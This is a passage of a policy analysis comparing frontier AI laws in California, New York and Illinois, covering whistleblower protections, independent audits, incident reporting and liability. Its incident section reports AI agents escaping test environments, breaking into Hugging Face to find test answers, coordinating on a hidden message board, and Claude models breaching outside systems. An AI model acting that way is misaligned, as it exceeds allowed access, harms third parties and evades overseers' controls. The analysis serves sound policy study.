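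The act also makes retaliation risky. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal or other retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. A court can order temporary relief during the case and award legal fees to an employee who wins. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who complained, and share complaints every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the complaint accuses.

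These protections are narrower than the ones California's legislators considered in July 2025. The draft that Bennett analysed also covered contractors, freelancers, unpaid advisers and board members, and it would have stopped developers from using contracts to silence outside firms that help them assess catastrophic risk. The final act has neither provision. An outside evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement and then finds something alarming gets no protection from SB 53's whistleblower rules. California's general whistleblower law still protects employees outside the safety teams when they report a violation. The legislature therefore removed the audit requirement and also reduced protection for people who could have done part of the auditors' work.

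New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower clause. The original bill had one, and Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* reported penalties of up to $10,000 per violation for each employee who suffered retaliation. An amendment removed the clause before the legislature passed the bill. Assemblymember Alex Bores, the sponsor, said his office thought New York's labor law already covered most, and perhaps all, of the same conduct, according to MultiState. This explanation is more convincing for employees who report a breach of the act than for those who report a danger that breaks no rule. The gap may matter less because most of the major developers are in California.

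Whistleblowers have some advantages over auditors. They can report a problem on the day it happens, perhaps before the model is released, and they may know about things an auditor would never think to ask about. But a regulator can't schedule their reports as it can an audit, and if the few people who know about a breach are loyal, frightened or busy, nobody reports it.

### An invented case

Suppose a developer large enough to fall under all these rules has promised in its published plan that specialists will test every new model for its ability to help a novice produce a dangerous pathogen. The specialists fall behind schedule, so managers release a model without the test, and the company certifies that it has complied with its plan. Six people know the certification is false, and the model has so far harmed nobody.

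Under the 2025 proposal, the company would have broken both its duty to follow the plan and the ban on false statements. Its system card has to summarise the tests and their results, so a careful reader who compares the card with the plan may notice if the pathogen test is missing. The managers could redact that part with a short justification, since details of a biological test are an obvious candidate for the public safety exemption. They could also write that the model passed. Either way, outsiders would have nothing to check. One of the six employees would then have to come forward, relying on the company's own procedure and whatever protection existing law provides. Even if the attorney general heard about the breach, the company would have 30 days to cure it, perhaps by running the test late.

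Under SB 53, the managers would face a similar choice when they wrote the transparency report. That report must also disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved, so readers might learn that no outsider had assessed the model for biological risks, but not that nobody inside the company had either. Incident reporting wouldn't help, because skipping a test is not in itself a critical safety incident. The main difference is that those of the six employees whose job is to assess such risks could go straight to the attorney general, use the state's whistleblower hotline, or complain anonymously inside the company and expect monthly updates.

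The RAISE Act, once it takes effect, will require the same published documents but give the employees no protection of its own. It does authorise its new office to consider additional reporting and publication requirements, such as having developers send their safety frameworks to the office. If the office also asked developers to list each test their framework promises and the date they completed it, managers could hide a skipped test only by lying directly to a regulator. But the act doesn't require the office to ask for such a list, and the office would still have only the company's word that the tests were done.

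An auditor would list the tests promised in the plan and ask for the record of each one. There would be no record of the pathogen test. To hide the omission, the managers would have to forge data or mislead the auditor, which would involve more people and leave more evidence. With annual audits, though, the auditor might not discover the omission until almost a year after the release, when millions of people could already have used the model. The greater benefit may come earlier, when the managers decide whether to skip the test, because they would know that an auditor would ask for the results.

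If the plan is vague and promises only "appropriate biological evaluations," the company can skip a particular test without breaking its word, and an auditor who checks only for compliance will find nothing wrong. California's draft audit clause of July 2025 would have addressed this by requiring auditors to report any passage in the plan too unclear for them to judge whether the company had complied. Any binding disclosure law gives companies an incentive to write vague plans, and such a rule would also work against that incentive.

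### How the audits left the bills

Legislators have written audits of this kind into frontier AI bills in three states, and only Illinois has enacted them.

| Bill | What the auditor would check each year | Who would receive the findings | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Compliance with the bill | The public and the attorney general in redacted form, with full records for the attorney general on request | The governor vetoed the bill |
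| RAISE Act as introduced, New York, 2025 | Compliance with the bill's requirements | The attorney general | Legislators removed the clause before passing the bill |
| SB 53 in committee, California, July 2025 | From 2030, compliance with the company's own plan and the plan's clarity | The company in full, the attorney general in summary | The Assembly removed the clause by 5 September 2025 |
| SB 315, Illinois, 2026 | From 2028, compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks | The public, through a published report | Enacted |

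In the parts of his SB 1047 veto message that Bennett quotes, Governor Newsom complained that the bill singled out the largest models whether or not they were used in risky settings, so the veto is poor evidence that he objected to audits. SB 53 did not require audits when Senator Wiener first added transparency duties to it in early July 2025. NBC News' *Anthropic backs California bill that would mandate AI transparency measures* named SB 1047's annual audits as one of the main differences between the two bills.

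In July 2025, the Assembly's privacy committee proposed adding audits to SB 53, citing New York and the governor's working group, which had recommended third-party assessment. Bennett wrote that the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature had just passed, required independent audits, and called this arguably the most significant difference between the two bills. He seems to have been describing an earlier version. The bill as introduced in the New York State Senate has a section on employee protections and refers to an audit report, but MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* reported that amendments had removed both the audits and the employee protections before the bill passed. The amendments followed concerns about the cost and effectiveness of audits. The New York requirement that California's committee cited had therefore already been removed, although the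 committee's other reasons didn't depend on it.

The committee's clause would have required a developer to give its auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The auditor would have needed at least one person with expertise in corporate compliance and one with technical expertise in the safety of these models. Within 30 days of finishing, the auditor would have sent the attorney general a high-level summary. The state would have kept the summary out of public records requests and used it in an anonymised annual report, so the public would have learned that audits had found problems, but not at which company.

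SB 53's audit clause lasted less than two months. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) still listed it on 26 August. A Senate floor analysis from the California Legislature (2025) dates the Assembly's rewrite of the bill to 5 September, while Transformer's newsletter of about the same day put the clause's removal in the previous week. Legislators probably agreed to remove it at the end of August and published the new text a few days later. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 only after the clause was removed, so its endorsement doesn't show whether it would have supported the bill with audits.

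SB 53 kept two disclosure requirements about outside assessors. A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. For each new or substantially modified frontier model, the company must also summarise the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. A company that used none could lawfully say so in the summary, and probably in the framework too. New York's act has the same two provisions, except that the framework must describe the company's approach "in detail".

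The July draft of SB 53 would have required developers to disclose much more, including how long outside assessors had access to the model before release, whether those assessors were independent, and what limits the company had placed on their work or on what they could say about it. Those facts help distinguish a serious evaluation from a token one. A company can now report that evaluators took part without disclosing that they had two days of access and no right to publish. Neither version of the disclosure, however, would reveal whether a company kept its promises, because both concern evaluations of models.

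### Whether competent auditors exist

The usual objection to requiring audits is that hardly anyone is qualified to do them. In the March 2025 consultation on the California working group's draft, respondents cited an immature field, a lack of standards and measurement science, and evaluators' difficulty getting access to models. Bennett reported these concerns and defended a start date of 2030 because of them.

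But the summary he quotes says that the comments were about third-party evaluations, which respondents "sometimes referred to as audits". Most of the problems they listed concern evaluation. Measuring how much a model helps someone make a weapon is an unsolved scientific problem, while checking whether a company ran the test it promised is closer to ordinary compliance work. An auditor without technical knowledge could still mistake a superficial test for a real one, which is why the Californian draft required both compliance and technical expertise. Even so, the shortage of evaluators is a weaker argument against audits than it first appears.

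The committee also argued against waiting for a market to develop first, because few firms will train specialists to audit frontier developers while no developer has to hire them. A legal duty with a distant start date gives prospective auditors reason to expect customers. But a first audit in 2030 could have come more than three years too late, since Anthropic had told California that powerful AI might arrive as early as the end of 2026.

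The other worry is that developers will choose lenient auditors. In all the schemes in the table, the developer hires the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please the developer. The working group had listed freedom from commercial and contractual ties to developers as a strength of third-party assessment, and an auditor paid by the developer lacks that freedom. California's draft prohibited auditors from knowingly misrepresenting or omitting material facts, but it capped the penalty at $10,000 per violation, which would do little to deter a firm with a valuable contract to protect. Under the draft, only the company would have received the full report, so rival auditors and researchers could not have checked it for careless work.

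This worry is a better argument for improving the rules on auditors than for self-certification. A company that certifies itself has an even stronger interest in a favourable result than an auditor it hires, and has no separate professional reputation to lose. The cost of audits is also a modest objection when the duty applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million. A more serious risk is that a lenient audit gives false comfort, because the public and officials may trust a favourable report more than the company's own statement.

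### Illinois and other steps since 2025

In mid-2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Its law, SB 315, uses the same computing power and revenue thresholds as California and New York. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The law firm Cooley (2026) called this a significant change from self-reported compliance and compared it to the audits required by the European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms.

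Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. Skadden says it covers compliance with the act's obligations and the company's internal controls. DLA Piper (2026), which quotes the statute, says the audit checks compliance only with the section on frontier AI frameworks, and Wilson Sonsini agrees. The narrower reading seems safer to rely on. Under that reading, an audit would still catch the skipped pathogen test if Illinois, like the other two states, requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but it might not cover a failure to report an incident.

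Illinois's law addresses several objections to earlier audit clauses. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards. The developer must give the auditor unredacted versions of its published documents, so the auditor could see that the missing test was absent even if a redaction hid this from the public. The auditor's report must describe any failure to comply and make recommendations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the law has detailed rules on conflicts of interest and on publishing the report. Publication could help outsiders recognise a lenient auditor. The same firm says Illinois goes beyond California by requiring an anonymous internal channel, monthly updates and quarterly summaries for directors, but SB 53 already requires all of these.

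As of December 2026, no developer has had to undergo an audit under the Illinois law, so there is no evidence of how well such audits work. The first will take place in 2028, after the period in which Dario Amodei expects powerful AI to arrive. Still, the law undermines the claim that legislators could not have written a workable audit duty soon after 2025. Illinois legislators wrote one for the same kind of company within about a year of Anthropic's proposal, and delayed its start to give auditors time to prepare.

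Other legislators have proposed similar duties. A bill in the New York State Senate would add annual third-party verification to the RAISE Act. It would bar a developer's affiliates from serving as verifiers, but that alone would not exclude a consultancy that earned most of its income from the developer. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would go further than Illinois. According to *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, a federal official would license and oversee independent verifiers, who would continually assess whether the largest developers had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. They would judge the quality of a plan as well as compliance with it. Licensing would also let the government remove lenient verifiers. Neither bill is known to have become law.

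California has considered AB 1405, which concerns AI auditors, and SB 813, which concerns outside checks on AI developers. Bennett listed AB 1405 among several AI auditing bills that had met the same complaint about a shortage of auditors. The final terms of both bills, and whether either requires frontier developers to accept an audit as of December 2026, remain unconfirmed.

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. The news agency ANI reported both pledges in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). An evaluator inside the company might notice a skipped test within days, while an annual auditor could take months. That depends on whether the evaluator can see records of the company's conduct as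 well as its models, and on whether the company can end the arrangement or veto what the evaluator publishes. Anthropic had already proposed legal rules for outside evaluators in its June 2026 framework.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). By signing, the companies accepted that someone outside the company should check its conduct. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company could dismiss its auditor after a bad report without breaking the law.

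SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its use of third-party assessors in its framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer fails to comply with that framework. If Anthropic or OpenAI wrote its commitment to embedded evaluators into its framework, with terms on access and publication, California could enforce that commitment. The company could later amend the framework, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

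## Reporting of safety incidents

Legislators who require companies to report incidents have to decide which events count, what a company must know before the deadline starts to run, how long it then has to report, which public body receives the report, and who else may read it. A weak choice on one can undo good choices on the others, as when a law sets a 24-hour deadline but covers hardly any events.

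Anthropic's 2025 proposal does not require developers to report safety incidents. Its closest substitute is the system card. A card published on release day can describe tests the company has already run, but not a theft or an accident that happens two months later. The developer would not have to update the card until it substantially changed the model. A model that the company only tested or used internally would have no card.

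An accident might still become known indirectly. If a company promised in its safety plan to keep its models contained and one escaped, it could no longer honestly certify that it had followed the plan. But it would not have to describe the escape or report it to any authority.

Anthropic gave no reason in the July post for leaving out incident reports. It is unlikely to have objected to them in principle, since it praised SB 53 for including them in September and December 2025 and proposed its own 15-day rule in June 2026.

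### The rules in California and New York

The table compares the reporting rules in SB 53, as the California Legislature enacted it, with those of the amended RAISE Act in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026).

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Who must report | Any frontier developer, whatever its revenue | The same |
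| What starts the clock | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to believe so reasonably |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same |
| Usual recipient | Office of Emergency Services | The new office in the Department of Financial Services |
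| Public access to reports | None; they are exempt from the public records law | None; they are exempt from the freedom of information law |
| Anonymised annual summary for elected officials | From 2027 | From 2028, with any recommended changes to the law |

In both states, a report includes the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short, plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report as it learns more. This matters most in New York, where the developer may not find out much within the three-day deadline. The public can also file reports, but officials don't have to review them.

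According to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*, Governor Hochul first proposed extending the RAISE Act's reporting deadline from 72 hours to 15 days, the same as California's, and industry groups lobbied hard for her changes. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* later presented the law's 72-hour deadline as an advantage over California's law.

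When the reporting period starts may matter as much as how long it lasts. In California it starts when a developer discovers a critical safety incident. A company could argue that it had discovered only odd behaviour, and not an "incident", until its lawyers decided that the definition applied. New York's reasonable-belief test mostly rules out that argument. Neither state directly requires a company to look for incidents, though both require large developers to describe in their published frameworks how they identify incidents.

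Both laws also try to prevent duplicate paperwork. The state office may let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead if it is at least as strict. New York would still get a copy of each report, while California might get nothing. This partly answers the law firm Wiley's concern that New York's law, with its 72-hour rule, adds another state standard when the Trump administration wants a single federal one.

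### What counts as an incident

New York's definition of a "critical safety incident", in New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), follows California's almost word for word. It covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves), or alters or removes them, and death or bodily injury results.
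2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

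On a natural reading, harm from a catastrophic risk means harm on the scale in the statutes, which is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage. Theft of the weights and loss of control count only if they lead to death or injury. Deception of the developer is the only trigger that can apply before anyone is harmed. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a leading American model, the developer would not owe either state an incident report until the theft had led to death or injury.

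The 24-hour rule has the same weakness, because it applies only to an event that already meets the definition. If a model escaped its developer's control and interfered with a hospital's computers, but had not yet injured a patient or deceived its developer, the event would not be a critical safety incident. The developer would not have to report it within 24 hours, though most companies would presumably call the police anyway.

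LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points to a related gap. SB 53 protects a safety employee who reports a specific and substantial danger to public health, but the company has no duty to tell the Office of Emergency Services about the same danger. The law's whistleblower part uses slightly wider wording, under which theft of model weights also counts if it causes only property damage. That wording helps determine which employees the law protects but doesn't change what the company must report.

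The narrow definition fits poorly with the legislature's reasons for wanting reports. Lawmakers wrote in SB 53's findings that timely reporting would inform authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", and the New York State Senate used the same words in its amendment. Under a definition based mainly on injuries, officials will usually learn about a risk after it has hurt someone.

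New York's original trigger for reporting was much wider. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the bill that passed in June 2025, defined a "safety incident" to include a model acting other than at a user's request, the theft or escape of its weights, a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorised use of the model. An event counted even if it injured no one, as long as it provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, the bill's term for harm on a catastrophic scale. In March 2026, legislators kept New York's fast deadline but replaced this definition with California's, which leaves out most of the events the deadline would have covered.

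### The case for reports, and the objections

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, California's system is meant to track severe or high-risk events and deal with them promptly. Officials who receive reports from every developer can also see patterns that no single company can. A model may get out of its test environment because of one engineer's mistake, but if this happens at three companies in four months, the industry probably has a problem with how it runs tests, and the remaining developers should check their own.

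That second benefit depends on officials passing the warning on, and the statutes do little to make that happen. California's Office of Emergency Services and attorney general may send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. New York's office may send them to any other governmental entity and must consider sending them to the attorney general. Neither law sets up a way to alert other developers. An official could perhaps issue a general warning without naming the company, but the only regular output is the annual summary, and a developer might learn of a weakness from it almost a year late.

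Critics of reporting duties worry that they will produce too many reports. Both states can fine a large developer that fails to report, so a cautious company might report every anomaly, making the serious incidents harder to find. New York's June 2025 wording was open to this objection, because AI agents often take steps that no user asked for, and a nervous lawyer could read many of them as evidence of increased risk. The enacted definition is more likely to produce too few reports. Ziosi and colleagues, writing ten months after SB 53 took effect, thought California still had to ensure that the government received enough information on serious incidents, and listed how to sort incident reports among the state's early design choices. The state has at least gained some expertise for this work, since one of the report's writers, Michael Chen, now works at the Office of Emergency Services.

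The complaint about vague triggers is stronger. The phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk" has no agreed measure, and the company that must apply it has an interest in concluding that the risk hasn't increased. Some vagueness is unavoidable in a rule meant to cover unforeseen events, and officials can reduce it with examples and guidance. New York's office can make rules and must include any changes it recommends to the law in its annual report. In California, the Department of Technology's yearly review covers the definitions of a frontier model and the two classes of developer but not the definition of an incident, and no official has a standing duty to report flaws in that definition.

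The third objection is that reports could leak details useful to attackers. California's legislature made the reports confidential because it found that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. But confidentiality doesn't secure the state's own computers, and an office that held descriptions of unrepaired weaknesses at every major developer would be an attractive target. SB 53 limits access to reports about internal use to staff with a specific need to know, but sets no such limit for other incidents. Leaving technical detail out of the first report would be a more reliable protection, and the law allows this because it requires only a "short and plain statement".

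CalMatters (2025) noted that even the versions of the reports that reach lawmakers may omit what companies call trade secrets. The first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Until it is published, the public has no official count of reported incidents and cannot tell whether a low count would reflect safe models or a narrow definition of an incident.

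### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Three events in 2026 show how the definition applies in practice. No court is known to have interpreted it, so the conclusions here are interpretations of its wording, except where officials have taken a position. New York's law was not yet in force when any of the events occurred.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, on cybersecurity problems. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for answers to help them pass the test.

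The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July and told law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack and announced this the next day, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found they had already been cancelled.

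Three of the four triggers plainly don't fit. The triggers for theft of weights and loss of control require death or injury, and nobody is known to have died or been injured, even though OpenAI clearly lost control of its agents. The damage was also far below catastrophic scale. The agents reached Hugging Face's internal systems, but *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the test, along with some operational records of searches.

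It is less clear whether the agents deceived the developer. Fortune (2026) reported on 26 August that an independent review by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, focused on a secret message board that the agents used to work together. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the board, all of which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, and about 700 that joined the attack. A lawyer arguing for a report would say that secretly coordinating around the developer's barriers is a deceptive technique that subverts its controls. A lawyer for the company would reply that the agents were trying to solve a test, and that getting past a barrier is different from deceiving the people who built it. One of Hugging Face's own investigators gave the second argument some support by saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

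The exception for evaluations probably wouldn't exempt OpenAI. It covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI designed this one to measure skill at security problems. The duty to report would therefore depend on whether the episode demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. The small loss of data suggests that it didn't. But the statutes include autonomous cyberattacks and escapes from control among the ways a catastrophe could happen, and here hundreds of agents did both at once. On balance, the statutes could be read to require a report, but not clearly enough for anyone to rely on that reading.

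California officials, however, said that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A court could still disagree, but developers now have an official statement to cite when they decide not to report something similar. Senator Wiener responded that Newsom should have gone with the original draft, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024 (Pho, 2026).

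Neither state's deadline would have made a difference, because OpenAI went public on 21 July. Counting from 20 July, New York's 72 hours would have run until 23 July and California's 15 days until 4 August. An earlier report would have been more useful. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of test environments. Under New York's June 2025 wording, those earlier escapes might have counted as critical failures of technical controls. Reporting them at the time could have led officials to ask how OpenAI was isolating its agents, before the agents reached Hugging Face.

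That would have required OpenAI to notice what was happening. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe, so better monitoring of its research systems could have helped it discover the incident sooner. A reporting deadline counted from discovery slightly discourages companies from installing such monitoring.

Anthropic's 2025 definition of catastrophic risk arguably fits the event better than either state's, because it sets no minimum for deaths or financial damage. But the proposal doesn't require developers to report events that meet the definition, so under it OpenAI could lawfully have kept this one private.

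### Anthropic's three breaches

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems at three outside organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) traced the incidents to misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Anthropic later said it planned to work with METR on an independent review.

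If the earliest breach happened in April, at least three months passed before the public heard about it. Whether that delay would have missed a legal reporting deadline depends on when Anthropic found out, which is unconfirmed. If it knew in April, California's 15-day reporting deadline would have passed by mid-May. If it found the breaches while reviewing old tests in late July, it disclosed them promptly.

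The deadline matters only if the breaches were reportable, and the case for that is weaker than with Hugging Face. There is no known death or injury and no sign of damage approaching $1 billion. The breaches may not have involved deception either, since a badly configured test may have left real systems within reach of models that were doing what the test asked. If so, the models didn't subvert their developer's controls, because those controls weren't in place. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* describes the models as breaking out of their test environments, which would somewhat strengthen the case for reporting.

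Even so, these breaches illustrate what a wider duty could achieve. Within about four months, two leading developers let models reach outsiders' systems during security tests. If Anthropic did learn of its first breach in the spring, a prompt report and a general warning from officials would have given OpenAI a reason to check its own testing arrangements before July.

### The Medicare portal

In another case from 2026, an OpenAI agent reportedly gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It remains unconfirmed when the access happened, when it was discovered and disclosed, and what the agent saw or changed. Without those dates, it is impossible to tell whether the reporting deadlines would have been met, but it is still possible to consider which facts, if confirmed, would bring the case under the definition of a safety incident.

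SB 53's reporting requirement would probably apply wherever the harm occurred, because the law covers any critical safety incident involving a frontier developer's models and doesn't require the harm to occur in California. The RAISE Act's coverage depends on the model's link to New York rather than the victim's.

The type of harm is the larger obstacle. An agent that read thousands of patients' records would seriously breach their privacy, but it would not cause bodily injury. Both states define property to include intangible property, so a lawyer might argue that compromised data counts as a loss, but the loss would still have to exceed $1 billion. The event could meet the definition if, for example, the agent altered records and a patient was injured by the wrong treatment as a result. Otherwise, only deception of OpenAI could trigger a report, regardless of how sensitive the data was.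 Australian law may impose separate duties.

### Changing the trigger

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget. This standard doesn't depend on injury. It would almost certainly cover the attack on Hugging Face, and it might cover Anthropic's breaches and the Medicare case, depending on what information the models could have reached.

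SB 53's definition of a frontier model already includes unreleased models, and its report form includes a question about internal use. OpenAI's request would therefore mainly add a duty to look for incidents and lower the threshold of harm. The published wording covers monitoring but not reporting, so the legislature would need to add that companies must report what they find. The wording also protects only third parties, so a developer might still not have to report the theft of its own weights or a model's sabotage of its internal safety research. New York's abandoned definition explicitly covered the theft, and would probably have covered the sabotage as a failure of controls.

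In September 2026 the legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws called the behaviour of OpenAI's agents a "warning shot" and asked the leading companies to negotiate a safety pact that outsiders would verify. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes them as saying that a pact was no replacement for government action, but that the technology would probably move faster than governments could. A pact could require companies to report incidents to each other, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act arranges. Companies would then have to admit failures to their competitors, whereas a public office can pass on a warning without naming the company involved.

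## Liability and penalties

People in this debate use "liability" to mean four different things, which a hypothetical case helps to separate. Suppose a developer promises in its published plan to install a filter that blocks requests for help with nerve agents. It never installs the filter but announces that it has. Someone then uses the developer's model to make a nerve agent, and 60 people die.

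The state could fine the company for lying in its announcement. It could also fine the company for breaching its duty by leaving out the filter, even if the company had announced nothing. Neither fine depends on the deaths, and the families would receive none of the money. To get compensation, they would have to bring a tort claim and show that the company's carelessness contributed to the deaths. A private right of action would also let them sue over the breach of the AI statute itself. Depending on how the legislature wrote it, they might not have to prove carelessness.

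Anthropic's 2025 proposal included both kinds of fine but nothing on compensation or private suits. Its ban on "intentionally false or materially misleading" statements is ambiguous. If "intentionally" applies only to "false", a company could break the rule with a misleading statement that it believed. The proposal also doesn't define "material violations", though the phrase presumably excludes trivial lapses.

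The 30-day right to cure seems to cover every violation, because the text makes no exceptions. That is sensible for a late document or a broken link. But if officials discovered in March that the filter was missing, the company could install it in April and pay no penalty. Companies would have little financial reason to comply before someone checked, and the proposal gives hardly anyone outside the company a way to do that.

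### Victims' existing rights

The proposal doesn't mention victims, so it leaves ordinary tort law in place, which in the United States is mostly state law. *AB 316 (Krell)*, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a different bill, states that existing California law makes everyone responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care or skill. The families in the invented case could therefore still sue if the 2025 proposal were law.

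SB 53, in AGORA's copy, and the RAISE amendment, in the New York State Senate's text, both state explicitly that their duties add to existing ones and do not limit any existing right or remedy. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) also rules out a private right of action, so a New Yorker cannot sue a developer merely for publishing its framework late. On a natural reading, a victim who brings an ordinary negligence claim could still cite a breach of the act as evidence of carelessness. The same section preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

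Anthropic's outline has no clause of this kind. The omission matters most at the federal level, because a federal statute could preempt state tort claims. Congress would displace those claims most clearly by barring states from enforcing any law, including judge-made law, on harm caused by frontier models. A ban on state "requirements" about catastrophic risk would be less clear, because courts would have to decide whether a jury imposes a requirement when it finds that a developer should have tested more.

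Even without such a clause, a developer could argue that a jury's verdict conflicts with the federal scheme. The argument would be weak under the 2025 proposal because it lets each company decide what its SDF contains. A developer could therefore satisfy both the federal statute and its ordinary duty of care by writing a careful SDF and following it.

A safe harbour would leave tort law in place but protect companies that meet some condition. Congress could provide, for example, that a developer is not liable for a catastrophe if it followed its SDF. A milder version would have courts presume that such a developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Either version, if added to the 2025 proposal, would let a company set the terms of its own protection by writing its SDF. Anthropic did not propose a safe harbour, and its June 2026 framework would preserve claims under state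 law.

### The dispute over SB 1047

A year before its transparency proposal, during the debate over SB 1047, Anthropic had wanted the law to do more for victims. Governor Newsom eventually vetoed that California bill. Business groups disliked the bill's emphasis on developers. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, argued that liability should rest with the user who intended harm, because a developer could not foresee or block every misuse. It also said that developers would hesitate to release open models, which anyone can copy and modify, if they were liable for uses they could not control. Venture capital firms, including Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, warned that liability would stifle small companies. According to Transformer, opponents also misleadingly claimed that developers could go to jail when others misused their products.

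Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill as it stood and proposed a different design in a letter of 23 July 2024 to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee. Companies developing models that cost more than $100 million to train would have to publish a safety plan, but could decide what went into it. Before any harm occurred, the state would enforce little more than honesty about the plan. After a catastrophe, the developer would share liability if its plan fell short of best practice or relevant standards in a way that materially contributed to the harm, even if a user had partly caused the catastrophe. The Los Angeles Times (2024) described the proposal as a shift from enforcement before harm to responsibility for causing catastrophes.

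In response to the chamber of commerce, Anthropic wrote that if a terrorist used a laptop to plan an attack, courts would rightly not blame the manufacturer, because it had no realistic way to prevent the attack. But a developer can train an AI model to avoid destructive behaviour. Anthropic concluded that developers have a duty to investigate potentially catastrophic uses and take reasonable measures against them.

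Legislators then accepted many of Anthropic's changes. The bill had required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe, which is close to guaranteeing the result. The amended bill required "reasonable care", the ordinary negligence standard, which concerns the developer's conduct. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, reported this change and the removal of a rule that companies submit safety reports under penalty of perjury. It also reported that the attorney general could now seek a court order only after a catastrophe, but the final text contains no such limit.

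The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the final version of SB 1047, allowed the attorney general to sue for damages, punitive damages and court orders. It gave victims no new right to sue and did not specify how they would receive any damages the state won. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could consider the quality of its safety plan, how closely it had followed the plan, and how the plan compared with those of similar developers. The bill voided contract terms that shifted liability to users in exchange for access. It also let courts hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had arranged their corporate structure to avoid paying.

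Anthropic wrote to Newsom on 21 August 2024 that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It still worried that the state could sue before any harm had occurred, but it praised the bill for tying a developer's liability to the quality of its plan (Anthropic, 2024). It also argued against relying on transparency alone, warning that companies could declare very weak safety practices and face only "the very soft incentive of public disapproval". To add harder incentives, it suggested stronger liability for catastrophes, private regulators with a stake in preventing them, or regulation of insurance.

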